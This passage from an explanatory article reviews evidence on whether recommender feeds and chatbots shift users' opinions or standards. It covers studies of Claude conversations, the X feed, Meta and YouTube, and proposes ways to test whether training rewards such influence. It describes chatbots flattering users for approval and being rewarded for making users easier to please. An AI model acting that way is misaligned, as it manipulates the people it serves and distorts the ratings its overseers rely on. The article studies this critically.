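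The users with false beliefs had been fooled, at least in part. A change in a user's values would be closer to a change in the standards by which the user judges the system. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments, but their method could detect one only if the user recognized the harm during the same conversation. It would therefore miss users whose standards had really changed, because they would see nothing to complain about.

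Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trained on these ratings without correcting for this could reinforce risky behavior. But the ratings don't show that being influenced made people give higher ratings, because many of these users had come looking for validation and may have rated the conversation highly for providing it.

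The share of rated conversations with such risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Possible causes include changes in Claude's behavior, in who leaves ratings, and in how much those people trust AI.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Randomized experiments can separate a system's influence from what its users already wanted. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports one conducted on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. At the time, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed the newest posts from accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to either feed for about seven weeks, so some had to switch while others kept the feed they already used.

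| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed on chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed on algorithm | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritized issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
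| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

Switching the algorithm on made political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Switching it off had no significant effect, although that comparison involved about three times as many people. Neither change affected people's party identification or their hostility toward the other party.

People who switched the algorithm off still resembled those who kept it on, as we would expect if exposure had a lasting effect. But the experiment never switched it on and then off for the same people. Those who started with the chronological feed had chosen it over the default, so they may have reacted differently because of their personalities. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other measured traits and still found the asymmetry, but acknowledge that they can't rule out the influence of unmeasured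 traits.

If the effect lasts, it may persist in the lists of accounts people follow as well as in their minds. Users who switched the algorithm on began following more conservative activists. Even on the chronological setting, their feeds would then have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. In a DR-MDP, the list of followed accounts is part of the state of the world, not of the user's cognitive state. Users may follow a new account because their tastes have changed or because they have discovered one that suits the tastes they already had. Resetting the lists of randomly chosen users would show how much of the effect depended on those lists.

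The algorithm also increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations among those who switched it on. Their changed opinions may not have caused this, because the algorithm selected more popular posts, which averaged 13,212 likes compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. It is also unclear whether the algorithm promoted conservative posts because they raised engagement or because of the company's choices. The experiment therefore shows that a deployed system changed users' opinions, but not that this change increased engagement.

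### Null results on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube

Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms found no such influence. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), researchers moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and were much less active there, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. This is compatible with the result on X, where switching the algorithm off had no effect on attitudes either. An experiment that only removes an algorithm can't detect an effect that persists after its removal.

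The fall in activity is harder to interpret. If the algorithm had made people keener on social media in general, some of their extra activity might have continued without it. But if it had given them a taste for posts that only an algorithm could supply, they would have lost interest faster once it was gone. The experiment can't show whether this happened or, more simply, the chronological feed was duller.

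*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports another experiment from the same election, which reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. The reduction had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims. This casts doubt on the idea that like-minded feeds were keeping people polarized at the time, though this experiment too came after years of exposure.

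Experiments on individual users also miss effects that reach all users at once. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) points out that a ranking algorithm may change attitudes indirectly, by rewarding people for producing certain kinds of posts. Someone with a chronological feed still reads posts that others wrote to rank well. The paper's study of Twitter found that posts chosen for engagement left readers with a worse view of their political opponents than chronological posts did, but it measured those views immediately after each post.

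*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on the effect of adding slanted recommendations. The 8,883 participants used a copy of YouTube's interface. In three of the experiments, participants watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and after each one they chose the next from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the recommendations were evenly split.

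The slanted recommendations made liberals' video choices 6 percentage points more liberal and conservatives' choices 12 points more conservative. These shifts don't indicate a change in taste, because choosing at random from the slanted recommendations would have moved the choices by about 12 points. Policy attitudes mostly stayed the same, even though the experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two significant shifts in attitudes were 0.03 and 0.05. A fourth experiment assigned people to increasingly extreme videos.

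Watch time is closer to what a recommender maximizes, and it sometimes changed a lot. Among moderates who started with a liberal video, slanted recommendations added 7.3 minutes to sessions that averaged 23. Among those who started with a conservative video, they shortened sessions by 4.9 minutes. A recommender could therefore gain or lose a good deal of watch time by changing which videos it offers, without changing anyone's views. Liu and colleagues stress that they can't rule out effects from months of exposure or on small groups of vulnerable users, which are the cases where the formal models and the training experiments give most reason for concern.

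### From a changed user to a higher score

There is evidence that deployed systems influence people, which is the first link, and it is most convincing for X. Training can also reinforce behavior that wins approval, as it did with hearts at Meta and probably with thumbs-up ratings at OpenAI. But nobody has shown that a deployed system changed its users' standards and then got a higher score because of the change, so there is also no evidence that training has reinforced influence because it raises scores in this way.

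Companies could use their existing A/B tests to run a version of the rescoring test on real users. Suppose a company randomly gave half of its new users a warm chatbot for a month and the other half a plain one, then gave everyone the warm one. If those who had already used the warm chatbot rated the same kinds of replies higher than those who were new to it, the month of exposure would have made them easier to please. Companies could test a feed the same way, using watch time instead of ratings.

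The company could check whether training exploits such a change by training one version of the chatbot only on immediate ratings and another on the same users' ratings over the following weeks. If the second version changed its users more, and this raised their later ratings, all four links would be present.

Training on immediate ratings gives a chatbot little reward for changing its users slowly, which may be one reason nobody has observed the full loop. Companies have reasons to move away from these ratings. After the April episode, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, and Han and colleagues suggest training on signals such as retention and trust. These signals could penalize flattery that users come to regret, just as a longer horizon can discourage clickbait, but they would also reward a chatbot for making its users easier to satisfy.
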